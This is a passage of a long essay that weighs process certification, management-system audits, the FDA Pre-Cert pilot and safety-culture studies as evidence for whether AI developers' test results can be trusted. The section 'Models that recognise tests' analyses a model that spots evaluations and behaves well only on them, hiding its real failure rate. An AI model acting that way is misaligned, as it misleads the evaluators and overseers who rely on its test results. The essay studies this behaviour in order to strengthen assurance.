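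These replies are good arguments for reasoning with probabilities, but they don't supply the missing data. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to state even one or two such probabilities, and at Sizewell B nobody ever said how confident the regulators were in the figure they accepted. For AI developers, the calculation is more useful for identifying which belief a conclusion depends on than for producing a failure rate. In the worked example, the conclusion depends heavily on whether a poor developer could have influenced the tests. An outsider can investigate that without putting a number on the quality of the whole process.

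### What carries over to AI

Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in critical software, apply these arguments to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They start from the even-odds result, under which demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing. Aircraft makers don't need to test for that long because engineers can examine the design closely enough to be confident that few or no faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if engineers are 95% confident there are no faults, n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more failure-free hours.

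Good process evidence from an AI developer justifies less prior confidence in a system's safety than good process evidence from an aircraft maker. Training shapes a model's behaviour through a huge number of examples, and nobody understands the result well enough to rule out faults by inspecting it. Records of the data, training runs and approvals show that people worked carefully, but they don't explain why the model behaves as it does.

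Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, conclude that red teaming and other black-box tests give "very low confidence". In their view, AI evaluation lacks theories for inferring what people need to know from what a test measures. They still regard basic quality procedures and configuration management (tracking exactly which versions make up a system) as a minimum for trusting anything. Without them, nobody can be sure which system the evidence is about.

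How much this matters depends on the risk. A developer that wants to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 representative tests with no failures, which is quite feasible. Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism applies most strongly to the catastrophic harms that frontier safety frameworks cover. They speculate that the acceptable rate for these harms might be as low as one in a trillion.

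Bloomfield and Rushby's main proposal is to rely less on the model. Engineers would surround it with simpler components that they can check thoroughly, such as a conventional program that brakes a self-driving car when something is in its path. This works best when there is an obvious safe action. A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent of braking, and a filter that has to understand language would probably be another AI model with the same weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this difficulty, and for general-purpose systems they give more weight to layers of defence and to recovering from failures.

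### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, statistical tests must reproduce the real environment and sample it accurately, the grading must be correct, and the future must resemble the past. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately broke the first condition. A model that can tell when it is being tested could break it without anyone at the developer intending to cheat.

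Suppose a model fails on a fraction f of real requests but recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well on those. If the tests it recognises are otherwise typical, its failure rate under test is f(1 − r), and 300 tests without a failure show only that this rate is below about 1%. The upper limit on its real failure rate is then 2% if it recognises half the tests and 10% if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises 99%, there is effectively no limit.

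Testers don't know r. They can count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, but it may also recognise tests without saying so. Test results can also make a model look less safe than it is, if it takes a scenario for fiction and behaves worse than it would in real use.

In the worked example, test recognition weakens the evidence as much as tuning does. If the model from the poor process recognises 99% of the tests, it passes all 300 about 97% of the time, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.03. The results also stop being independent, because they all depend on one hidden fact about the model, whether it can spot this style of test.

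Observing real use avoids much of this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which a maker first releases a product to a few users and treats each period without failures as grounds for a wider release. The earliest users bear the most risk, and the method still needs strong prior confidence from development. It also requires the product and its surroundings to stay much the same, or the maker to show that the changes don't matter. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a software repair except to run the software for a long time without failures caused by the repair, because a bad repair can do unlimited harm. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months restarts that run each time, and the case for the new model again depends on how the developer made it.

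## Certifying the process or the organisation

Showing that flight software is safe enough through testing alone would take thousands of years, so regulators approve it largely on evidence of how engineers wrote and checked it. Other certifiers examine how managers run a company, whatever it makes. Someone relying on a certificate needs to know whether the certifier examined the product, the project that produced it or the company.

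### Matching the work to the danger

Makers of airliner software usually follow DO-178C, guidelines from 2012 that supplement the 1992 version, DO-178B. Engineers begin with the aircraft, asking what would happen if a function such as the autopilot failed. The worst answer sets the software's level. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the number of objectives that developers had to meet at each level under DO-178B:

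| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | – | D | 28 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can cause a catastrophe in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes. To expect no more than about one over the life of the fleet, engineers have to keep the rate of each to about one in a billion flight hours.

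An objective states what developers must achieve, such as a record linking each requirement to the code and the tests, and leaves the method to them. People outside the development team must do some of the checks. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in the code can change the decision it belongs to, and engineers have to write these tests from the requirements. Rushby points out that, besides making the testing thorough, this forces engineers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. DO-178B didn't explain these purposes, so a developer proposing a substitute technique could make the testing thorough but miss the other two.

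IEC 61508 is a general standard for computerised safety equipment, such as a system that shuts down a chemical reactor when pressure rises. Suppose the pressure becomes dangerous once in ten years, and the operator wants the vessel to burst at most once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which puts it at the third of four safety integrity levels. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) reproduces the ranges below. The last column gives the number of failure-free tests that would support the least strict figure per demand, calculated with the rule of three.

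| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous use | Failures per demand, in occasional use | Tests needed for occasional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 |

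Testing can therefore show much of the required reliability for equipment that acts only occasionally. It can't show that equipment in continuous use meets even Level 1, because statistical testing before release can't demonstrate a failure rate lower than about one in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, according to Habli and colleagues. Developers make up for this by working more rigorously, using techniques that the standard recommends for each level. According to *Software Safety Arguments*, a paper on aerospace software, developers and assessors accept that software made this way reaches the required level, even though the evidence may not demonstrate the failure rate.

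DO-178B is more cautious and states explicitly that a software level does not imply a failure rate. Regulators nevertheless tolerate 100 times fewer failures at Level A than at Level B, although Level A adds only one objective and more independent checking. Rushby calls the link between extra checks and lower failure rates a conundrum that has received little attention.

### The dispute over process evidence

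In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) argue that evidence about a process is a statistical claim about everything the process produces, so it can't guarantee any single product. They compare relying on it to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. Safety standards for baby walkers include a test of how much force it takes to tip one over, and regulators are very unlikely to ask how the manufacturer ran its design reviews. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford find it strange that regulators instead judge a pacemaker by generic standards for software development.

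Product tests have limits too. Tipping tests for baby walkers would not have shown whether a walker would fall down unprotected stairs, and Canada eventually banned all the walkers. A product test covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and tests for dangerous abilities in AI models have the same weakness.

Wassyng and colleagues think certifiers turned to process because it is easier to assess than finished software. Engineers don't agree on what to measure in the software and can't test it completely. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will hold 15, but a program that handles the inputs 10 and 20 correctly may still crash on 15.

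McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked whether there is evidence that risk falls as the standards' levels rise. McDermid's answer, quoted by Habli and colleagues, was that the evidence does not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. McDermid did not consider this assessment conclusive.

A committee of American experts reached a similar view in the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). Because software developers rarely make the same thing twice, sampling their output reveals less about their process than sampling a factory's output does. The committee accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but thought the correlation too weak to be evidence that a particular system is dependable. Even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

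These critics would keep process evidence. The committee wanted it to show, among other things, that the software in use is the software that engineers tested. Wassyng and colleagues would have certifiers specify the documents every project must deliver, then judge those documents and the finished software without considering how well the developer ran the project.

The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario shows what such an approach involves. In 1988, Canadian regulators were struggling to decide whether to license the software that would shut down its reactors. On the advice of the computer scientist Dave Parnas, they asked for mathematical proofs that the software was correct, and the owner delivered more than twenty large binders. The regulators granted the licence but ordered a complete redesign to make the software easier to maintain. This time, the owner and the regulators agreed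 in advance on what the owner would deliver, and the regulators later chose part of the system for engineers to walk them through. The second licensing process went much more smoothly. But this method requires engineers to specify exactly what the software should do, which is feasible for a shutdown system but which nobody is close to being able to do for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Why aviation software has a good record

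The best argument for process certification is the safety of airliners. When Rushby revised the paper around 2012, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false sensor readings. Those crashes fit a weakness Rushby had already identified. In essentially all the flight software failures he knew of, programmers had correctly implemented the wrong requirements.

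To estimate how much of the good record is due to the process, Rushby separates the chance that software has a dangerous fault from the chance that the fault causes a failure:

Chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if imperfect

"Perfect" here means that the software would never cause a safety failure, however long people used it. Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect, so they set the first term at 1 and typically ask for tests showing that the second is below one in 1,000. If they accepted that careful development leaves at most a one-in-ten chance of a fault, the tests would only have to show that the second is below one in 100. By the rule of three, that would take about 300 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

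Aviation regulators, by contrast, assume that imperfect software will fail. If the crash record showed a failure rate below one in a billion hours, the development process would have to leave less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault. Rushby doubts this. Software had contributed to several less serious incidents after far fewer than a billion hours of use, so its failure rate may be closer to one in 10 million hours, or worse. Aircraft makers also test whole systems heavily, although they don't claim credit for this under DO-178B. If that testing keeps the chance that faulty software fails below one in 1,000, the process may leave about a one-in-10,000 chance of a fault. That is still impressive, but testing may deserve much of the credit that people give to the process.

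Rushby also credits conditions outside the guidelines. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their lessons go into later standards. Aircraft designs change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. A few experienced companies with a strong safety culture do most of the work, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus supervise their suppliers closely. The US aviation regulator also authorises company engineers to carry out much of its oversight. These engineers may know the system better than any visiting inspector could, although the arrangement looks like a conflict of interest.

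Rushby therefore worried that companies were outsourcing software to firms without this experience and supervising them less closely. AI developers are in an even harder position because they replace models within months and have no comparable body of accident investigations. They could copy every objective in DO-178C and still lack much of what may have made it work.

### Process evidence as support for test results

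Habli and colleagues give process evidence a more modest role. They agree with the critics that a good process doesn't establish a failure rate, and think the argument for safety should rest on what the product does. But that argument relies on test results, and people need a reason to believe them, which process evidence can provide.

For example, an engineer can use test results to argue that software correctly prevents an air-to-air missile from launching too early. A reviewer should ask whether the testers were competent and independent of the designers, whether the tests covered every safety requirement, and whether they were run on the final code and the actual equipment. The more the safety argument relies on a result, the stronger the evidence about the testing should be.

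The same questions apply to an AI evaluation. Good records can show that the developer tested the version it released and checked the grading, without showing that its other models are safe. That is much easier to defend than the claim that good processes produce safe models, and defending it doesn't require showing a correlation across many companies.

Evidence about a developer's process supports a test result only if it covers the work that produced that result. A certificate for a developer's cloud operations doesn't make its biology tests more believable.

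### What research on the standards has found

In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) report coming across more than 250 software standards. They counted a standard as effective if using it properly improved the resulting software at a reasonable cost. They searched the literature and ran a few small studies of companies' own standards, but found no evidence that any existing standard was effective. They were more concerned that most standards were too vaguely written for anyone to tell whether they were effective. If two assessors can disagree about whether a company followed a standard, researchers can't easily compare companies that did with companies that didn't.

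Fenton and Neil accepted that process standards had worked in industries with repetitive production, such as car manufacturing.

Researchers had made little progress by 2014, when Graydon and Holloway of NASA organised a workshop on how to test the standards. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they found little compelling evidence that the standards work overall. They argue that regulators who rely on the standards are running an experiment without a plan for collecting the results.

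Aviation's good safety record doesn't convince them that following the standard makes software safe. Developers who follow it might build safe software because they are careful. Nobody had properly measured the correlation between following the standard and safety, partly because serious accidents are rare and assessors interpret the rules differently. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

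A standard could be useful even if the activities it requires do not themselves improve software. Graydon and Holloway suggest that it might keep out developers who lack the skill to comply, or give certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design. In the first case, a certificate would give outsiders some evidence of a company's skill.

Researchers could test parts of this by comparing the number of dangerous faults in software built to different levels, or by asking several assessors to judge the same evidence and seeing whether they agree. The fault comparison would require records that companies prefer to keep private. Research so far has not established what effect, if any, the standards have.

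### Certificates for management systems

ISO 9001, the best-known standard for quality management, can apply to a bakery or an aircraft maker. Managers have to set quality objectives, assign responsibilities, keep staff competent, control changes, audit their own work and correct the causes of problems. An auditor from a certification body reads the procedures, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

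ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The auditor checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and chooses controls to deal with them. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, event logs and ways for staff to report concerns. The organisation has to justify leaving any out.

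The certificate attests that the auditor found a management system that met the standard within a stated scope, not that any model is safe. The auditor doesn't have to test a model for dangerous abilities. The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. One developer might require 50 test prompts before a release and another 50,000, and both could pass if they justified their choices and followed their own rules. Wassyng and colleagues make the same point about the ISO 9000 family, which they think shows something about a company's care and competence but very little directly about any particular product.

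Several large AI companies have certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for services including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from many developers. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, and Google and Microsoft have them for some of their AI services. A certificate for a cloud service may not cover the team that trains the underlying model or decides whether to release it.

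A certificate should raise an outsider's confidence in a developer more when poor developers are less likely to get one. Suppose 90% of good developers pass the audit and 60% of poor ones do. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an outsider who was 50% confident that a developer was good would become 60% confident after learning it was certified. If only 9% of poor developers passed, that confidence would rise to 91%. Outsiders can't learn these pass rates from the wording of a standard, which is one reason to study what happens at certified firms.

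Article 17 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system. They need written policies and procedures covering 13 subjects, including design control, testing before, during and after development, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Providers must also set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Small companies can meet these requirements in proportion to their size.

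For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers check their own quality management systems. An outside body checks them in a smaller group of cases, including some biometric systems. Article 17 doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such, so it applies to a frontier developer only if the developer also provides a high-risk system. Audit duties for frontier models come from other rules.

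Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of the high-risk duties would begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The FDA's software Pre-Cert pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a more ambitious approach, in which a judgement about a company would replace part of the review of its products. In July 2017, it launched a pilot programme for software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that helps diagnose a disease. Developers update such software often, but the FDA worked under a legal framework from 1976. The FDA planned to "precertify" companies it trusted, which could then submit less information about each product and, in some cases, might not need a review before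 sale.

More than 100 companies expressed interest. The FDA chose Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more organisations the same questions.

The FDA considered company size, medical field and product risk when choosing participants for the pilot, along with a demonstrated record of quality. Studying good companies was a sensible way to learn what good practice looks like. But a pilot must also include weak companies to show whether an appraisal can detect them, and this one was not designed to measure how often a poor developer would pass.

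The appraisals covered five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a "proactive culture". The FDA's 2019 plan also included two levels of precertification. According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019), companies with little or no experience of delivering software could reach Level 1, while Level 2 required extensive experience and a proven record.

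FDA staff visited companies and held remote meetings, where they spoke to engineers, security specialists, and clinical, customer service and human resources staff. The final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes several degrees of maturity. Some companies could show that staff followed documented procedures. More mature companies could cite occasions when their own data had led them to change a process or make a device safer.

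The staff also collected more than 250 measures of performance, many of which overlapped because companies used different terms and formulas. They included the share of fixed defects that stayed fixed and the share of a product's problems that the company had identified as risks beforehand. AI developers could similarly report the share of problems found after a model's release that had appeared in its system card. This would help show whether a developer understands its models, although a developer could raise the figure by listing every problem it can imagine.

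The FDA tested the approach by having staff re-review products that the agency had already reviewed, using an appraisal summary and a shorter set of product information. In a mid-2019 update, the FDA reported that this material could be enough for a review. The final report, however, found that the summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who hadn't taken part in an appraisal. Reviewers needed either the full appraisal report or a simple statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without looking further.

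The FDA also planned to compare mock reviews of new products with the ordinary reviews, which still decided whether each product could go on sale. It had to limit the comparison to "De Novo" applications, a route for new kinds of device, and few products from the nine companies qualified. Any special conditions set through this route would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. The agency also couldn't require participants to provide extra information, and it struggled to compare what they volunteered.

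In the pilot, the FDA learned more from data on how well a company's processes worked over time than from the written procedures alone. But the early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The FDA concluded that future appraisers would need specialist training and criteria set in advance.

A company with excellent version control can still make an app that fails to detect heart disease. The FDA found that an appraisal of the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It couldn't yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

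The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, saying that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers and that a new one would need legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, an article for regulatory professionals, mentions an expert who had warned of this early on and felt vindicated. New legal powers alone wouldn't have made the appraisals a substitute for testing the devices. The pilot also didn't test its premise that consistent and rigorous processes result in safe and effective software.

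The FDA suggested that, in future, a company's general processes could be appraised once and the results applied to several products, while reviewers concentrated on each product's clinical performance, security and other specific risks. In AI, an assessor could similarly examine a developer's version records and release approvals once and keep checking that staff maintained them. Each new model would still need its own tests for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

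## Studies linking processes and safety culture to outcomes

The FDA ended its pilot without finding out whether companies with rigorous processes make safer products. Researchers in other fields have tested similar ideas, as Donabedian recommended. They scored many organisations on their safety culture, procedures or certificates, then checked whether the higher scorers had fewer accidents, defects or deaths. Most studies find a link, but it is usually weak, and the organisations differ in other ways that could explain it.

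### How strong the links are

Safety culture can be compared with outcomes across US nuclear plants because nearly all of them report the same performance figures. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) uses survey answers from 2,876 workers at 63 sites, 97% of the country's operating plants. In the summer of 2010, the workers rated statements about, for example, whether nuclear safety takes priority over production goals. The researchers averaged the scores at each site and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and 2011, including emergency shutdowns, inspectors' findings and complaints to the regulator.

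Sites with better scores tended to have fewer emergency shutdowns. The correlation was -0.37 in 2010 and -0.27 in 2011, where 0 means no link and -1 means a perfect inverse link. The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, ranging in size from 0.26 to 0.45. If there were no link, only about one of the 22 results would be significant by chance.

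Results for individual aspects of safety culture were less stable. Workers' ratings of their training had a correlation of 0.46 with shutdowns in 2010, the highest for any aspect, but only 0.09 in 2011. Ratings of different aspects were also correlated with each other. The correlation between ratings of management's commitment to safety and ratings of decision-making quality was 0.93, so having both ratings is little more informative than having one.

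A correlation of 0.3 is typical of this research. Suppose process quality and outcomes both follow bell curves across an industry, and someone picks two organisations at random. The chance that the better-run one also has the better outcome depends only on the correlation, r:

Chance = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

When r is 0.3, arcsin(r) is 0.305 radians, so the chance is 0.5 + 0.097, or about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

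| Correlation | Share of the variation in outcomes it accounts for | How often the better-run organisation has the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

The formula also implies that, at a correlation of 0.3, 60% of organisations in the better-run half of their industry have better outcomes than the median, compared with 40% of those in the other half, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

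If the correlation between how well organisations are run and their outcomes is 0.3, an organisation from the best-run tenth has a better outcome than one from the worst-run tenth about 78% of the time. A correlation of this size therefore helps somewhat in avoiding a very badly run organisation but is almost useless for ranking two similar ones.

Hospital studies have found similar or weaker links. Bradley, Herrin, Elbel and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, scored 962 US hospitals on how reliably they gave heart-attack patients the recommended care in 2002 and 2003. They compared the scores with the share of patients aged 66 or over who died within 30 days, adjusted for patients' risk. According to HealthDay's *Hospital Ratings Do Not Always Indicate Patient Outcomes*, the scores together accounted for only 6% of the variation in death rates between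 hospitals, as much as a single score with a correlation of 0.24 would.

Hospitals that reliably gave one recommended drug, such as aspirin, tended to give the others too, but how reliably they gave these drugs was only weakly related to how quickly they reopened blocked arteries. Similarly, the quality of a developer's biology tests may be a poor guide to the quality of its release controls.

Werner and Bradlow (2006, *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*) studied the scores that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, publishes to help patients choose a hospital. Hospitals at the 75th percentile on ten measures had only slightly lower death rates than those at the 25th (Patient Care, *Hospital Compare Web Site May Mislead Consumers*). An official at the agency that runs Medicare replied that the gap would probably have been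 larger if the researchers had used all 22 measures (California Healthline, *Hospital Mortality Rates Differ Little Despite Rankings*).

A later study by Ashish Jha and colleagues, summarised by the Commonwealth Fund (2007), found that patients at hospitals with high scores had 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each of three conditions. If the death rate were otherwise 10%, it would be about 8.6% to 9.4% at these hospitals. This difference matters a great deal across a country's hospitals but is a weak basis for judging any one of them.

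The link between process and outcomes can be weak even when the treatments work. If a drug saves one patient in 40, a hospital that gives it to 95% of patients instead of 85% saves only one more life in every 400 patients. Similarly, keeping version records might be essential to AI safety, but if nearly all developers keep them, checking for them would do little to identify the safer developers.

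Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) distinguish two reasons a hospital's good process score might go with better outcomes. The measured steps may improve care directly, or hospitals that carry them out may also be good at things nobody measures. They propose separating these by comparing the difference in hospitals' death rates with the difference that clinical trials of the treatments would predict. Researchers can't yet do this for AI developers because there are no comparable trials of release sign-offs or change approvals.

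Research on software has also found a favourable link, though in a narrower sample. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 products from one large IT company. They measured process maturity on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale for how well an organisation defines, measures and improves its software work. Products made with more mature processes had higher quality. Harter and colleagues found that these processes took extra effort but saved more by leaving fewer defects to fix, and that the products were finished sooner.

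Studying one company removes many differences between employers. But if the company's processes mature over several years, its tools may also improve and its programmers may gain experience, and either could explain any improvement in its software. A study of one company also can't show whether a mature company makes better software than a less mature rival.

Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects with the top maturity rating across four organisations. They found that most of the factors earlier researchers had linked to effort, quality and duration mattered less in these projects. This fits Shewhart's idea that a controlled process is predictable. But the sample included no lower-rated projects, so they had to compare their results with other people's studies, whose projects may have differed in other ways.

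### Which companies get certified

OHSAS 18001 was a certifiable standard for managing workplace safety, with a structure similar to that of ISO 9001. If certified companies have fewer injuries, certification may have made them safer, or safer companies may have been more likely to seek it.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with government data on injuries at individual US workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate the effect of certification itself, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group, which controls for differences between the groups that stay constant over time. They estimated that certification reduced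 total injury and illness cases by 20%.

The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, a company that sells such certificates. The estimate is only right if the two groups would have changed in the same way without certification, so BSI goes too far in presenting the result as conclusive proof. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might seek a certificate and fix dangerous machines in the same year, and the estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of those fixes.

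In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Danish researchers Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) compared 805 workplaces that became certified to the standard with 12,297 similar ones that didn't. The certified workplaces had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification and a 15% lower risk three years after it, so they had barely improved relative to the others. Dyreborg and colleagues note that workplaces may have improved while preparing for the audit, in which case the standard helped before certification.

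An outsider choosing between companies can treat a certificate as evidence of safety even if certification doesn't make companies safer, as long as safer companies are more likely to get certified. But when riskier companies are under more pressure to get certified, certified companies can be less safe than uncertified ones.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 5,147 Spanish companies. Construction had a higher share of certified companies than public administration and education (45% against 29%), but also more minor accidents per 1,000 employees (150 against 18). Within construction, however, certified companies had fewer minor accidents than uncertified ones (105 against 186 per 1,000 employees).

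The certified construction companies were also larger, and larger companies had slightly fewer minor accidents. Across the sample, certification, industry and size together accounted for only 4.8% of the variation in minor accidents and 0.3% in serious ones. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that many companies adopt the standard for their image without changing how people work.

Other researchers report better results. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that safety improved after certification at 211 US manufacturers, with larger gains where operations were complex and tightly linked. The Spanish researchers also cite a study of nearly 1,000 California companies in which injury rates fell slightly at those that adopted ISO 9001, which isn't a safety standard.

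ISO 45001 has since replaced OHSAS 18001. *Enhancing OSH Performance*, a study of the new standard, used data from 100 organisations and found fewer injuries and deaths at the certified ones. Given the American and Danish results, some of that difference probably existed before certification.

An AI developer might similarly seek a certificate because it is well run or because customers and regulators are worried about it. Comparing certified developers with uncertified firms that make less dangerous systems would confuse these two reasons, as comparing construction companies with schools does.

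### Accidents change safety culture too

In the nuclear study, the researchers ran the survey in the middle of 2010 and compared it with performance figures for the whole year. Some of the shutdowns and bad inspections came before the survey, and workers may have rated their plant's culture lower because of them. The 2011 figures avoid this problem, but in either year a plant with old equipment or a tight budget could have had both low morale and frequent faults. The researchers warn that their results can't establish cause and effect.

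*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis, which combines results from many earlier studies. It examined the direction of the link between injuries and safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of their workplace's safety policies and practices, usually measured by a survey. The researchers separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from studies that counted them before it. Across samples of work groups or whole workplaces, climate had a correlation of 0.24 with later injuries (11 samples) and 0.29 with earlier injuries (ten samples).

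These results suggest that injuries affect perceptions of safety at least as much as those perceptions predict injuries. However, the difference between 0.24 and 0.29 is too small to support a firm conclusion, and an earlier meta-analysis found that perceptions were more strongly linked to later injuries than to earlier ones. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found a correlation of 0.39 between group climate and accidents or injuries across six studies, but did not separate earlier injuries from later ones.

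The link also varied between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could range from 0.65 in the expected direction to 0.18 in the opposite direction, depending on the setting. The most consistent predictor was whether employees thought managers were committed to safety, with a correlation of 0.30. Climate scores also predicted injuries less well as the follow-up period grew longer. At an AI developer that doubles its staff in a year, the results of a culture survey could soon be out of date.

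Surveys can also exaggerate the link between safety climate and injuries by asking how dangerous the job is, as many have done. Roofers will report more danger than office workers and suffer more injuries, however seriously their employers take safety. When Beus and colleagues analysed these questions separately, the correlation with past injuries was 0.47, well above the figure for climate as a whole.

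People also rate themselves generously in surveys. In the nuclear study, workers rated their personal responsibility for safety at an average of 6.5 out of 7, and this score had little connection with their plants' performance. Scores for a "questioning attitude" among staff were more useful, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.48 with the number of complaints to the regulator in the two years. Just over half of the invited workers didn't respond, and they may have viewed their plants differently.

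If culture causes safety, improving the culture should reduce accidents. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of many kinds of programme, found only modest effects from attempts to improve safety climate, such as training leaders to communicate better. That could mean culture has a modest effect, or that a short course doesn't change the culture much.

### Unreported injuries and rare disasters

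The injury studies all rely on recorded injuries. David Michaels, a former head of the US federal workplace safety regulator, cited an estimate in testimony to a congressional committee that the government's injury survey captures 40% to 70% of cases. The American certification study used data from the same government agency.

Under-reporting can distort comparisons between workplaces because safety culture affects whether people report injuries. Suppose one factory has 10 injuries and its staff report 90% of them, while another has 15 and its staff, afraid of losing a bonus, report 40%. The records show nine injuries at the first factory and six at the second, so the more dangerous factory looks safer. A study that relied on those records could miss a real benefit of good culture or even associate good culture with more injuries.

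Incident counts for AI developers have the same problem, because a company that looks hard for misbehaviour by its models and publishes what it finds will report more incidents than one that doesn't look.

Rare outcomes are also difficult to study. If one plant can expect a disaster every 100 years and another every 50, the second is twice as dangerous. Yet there is a 97% chance that neither will have a disaster in a given year, and a 74% chance that neither will have one in ten years. Researchers would need to study a very large number of plants or wait a very long time to compare disaster rates, so they count smaller, more frequent problems instead.

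It is uncertain how well these smaller problems serve as proxies for disasters. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) separate the most severe software errors from the rest, and cite a fault that disabled an alarm system and slowed the response to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. A simple count of defects would give that fault the same weight as a minor one, such as a spelling mistake in a menu.

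A few deaths can also produce a large difference in average death rates. In the Spanish survey, certified companies had 0.59 deaths per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones had 0.05. If those averages give each company equal weight regardless of size, five or six deaths in firms with five employees each would be enough to produce the higher figure. The difference was statistically significant, but it does not establish that certification raises the death rate twelvefold.

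### How close these studies come to the AI question

Most of these studies compare an organisation's processes or culture with later outcomes. The question about AI developers is instead whether a company that tests its models well also has good process controls and is well run. Answering it requires a measure of testing quality, which is harder to find than a count of injuries.

One result from the nuclear study is the closest match to the work of an AI developer's safety testers, who look for problems in their own organisation. When US inspectors find a fault at a plant, they can attribute it to weaknesses in how the plant identifies and fixes its own problems. Plants with better safety culture scores had fewer of these findings, with correlations of 0.37 in 2010 and 0.27 in 2011. This is modest evidence that organisations with better safety culture are better at catching their own mistakes.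 But the inspectors' judgement is an imperfect measure, because they may look harder at a plant that already has a bad reputation.

Harter and Slaughter used 12 years of records from one company to track the quality of complex software from development to customer use. A similar study could compare an AI developer's system cards with the problems found after release.

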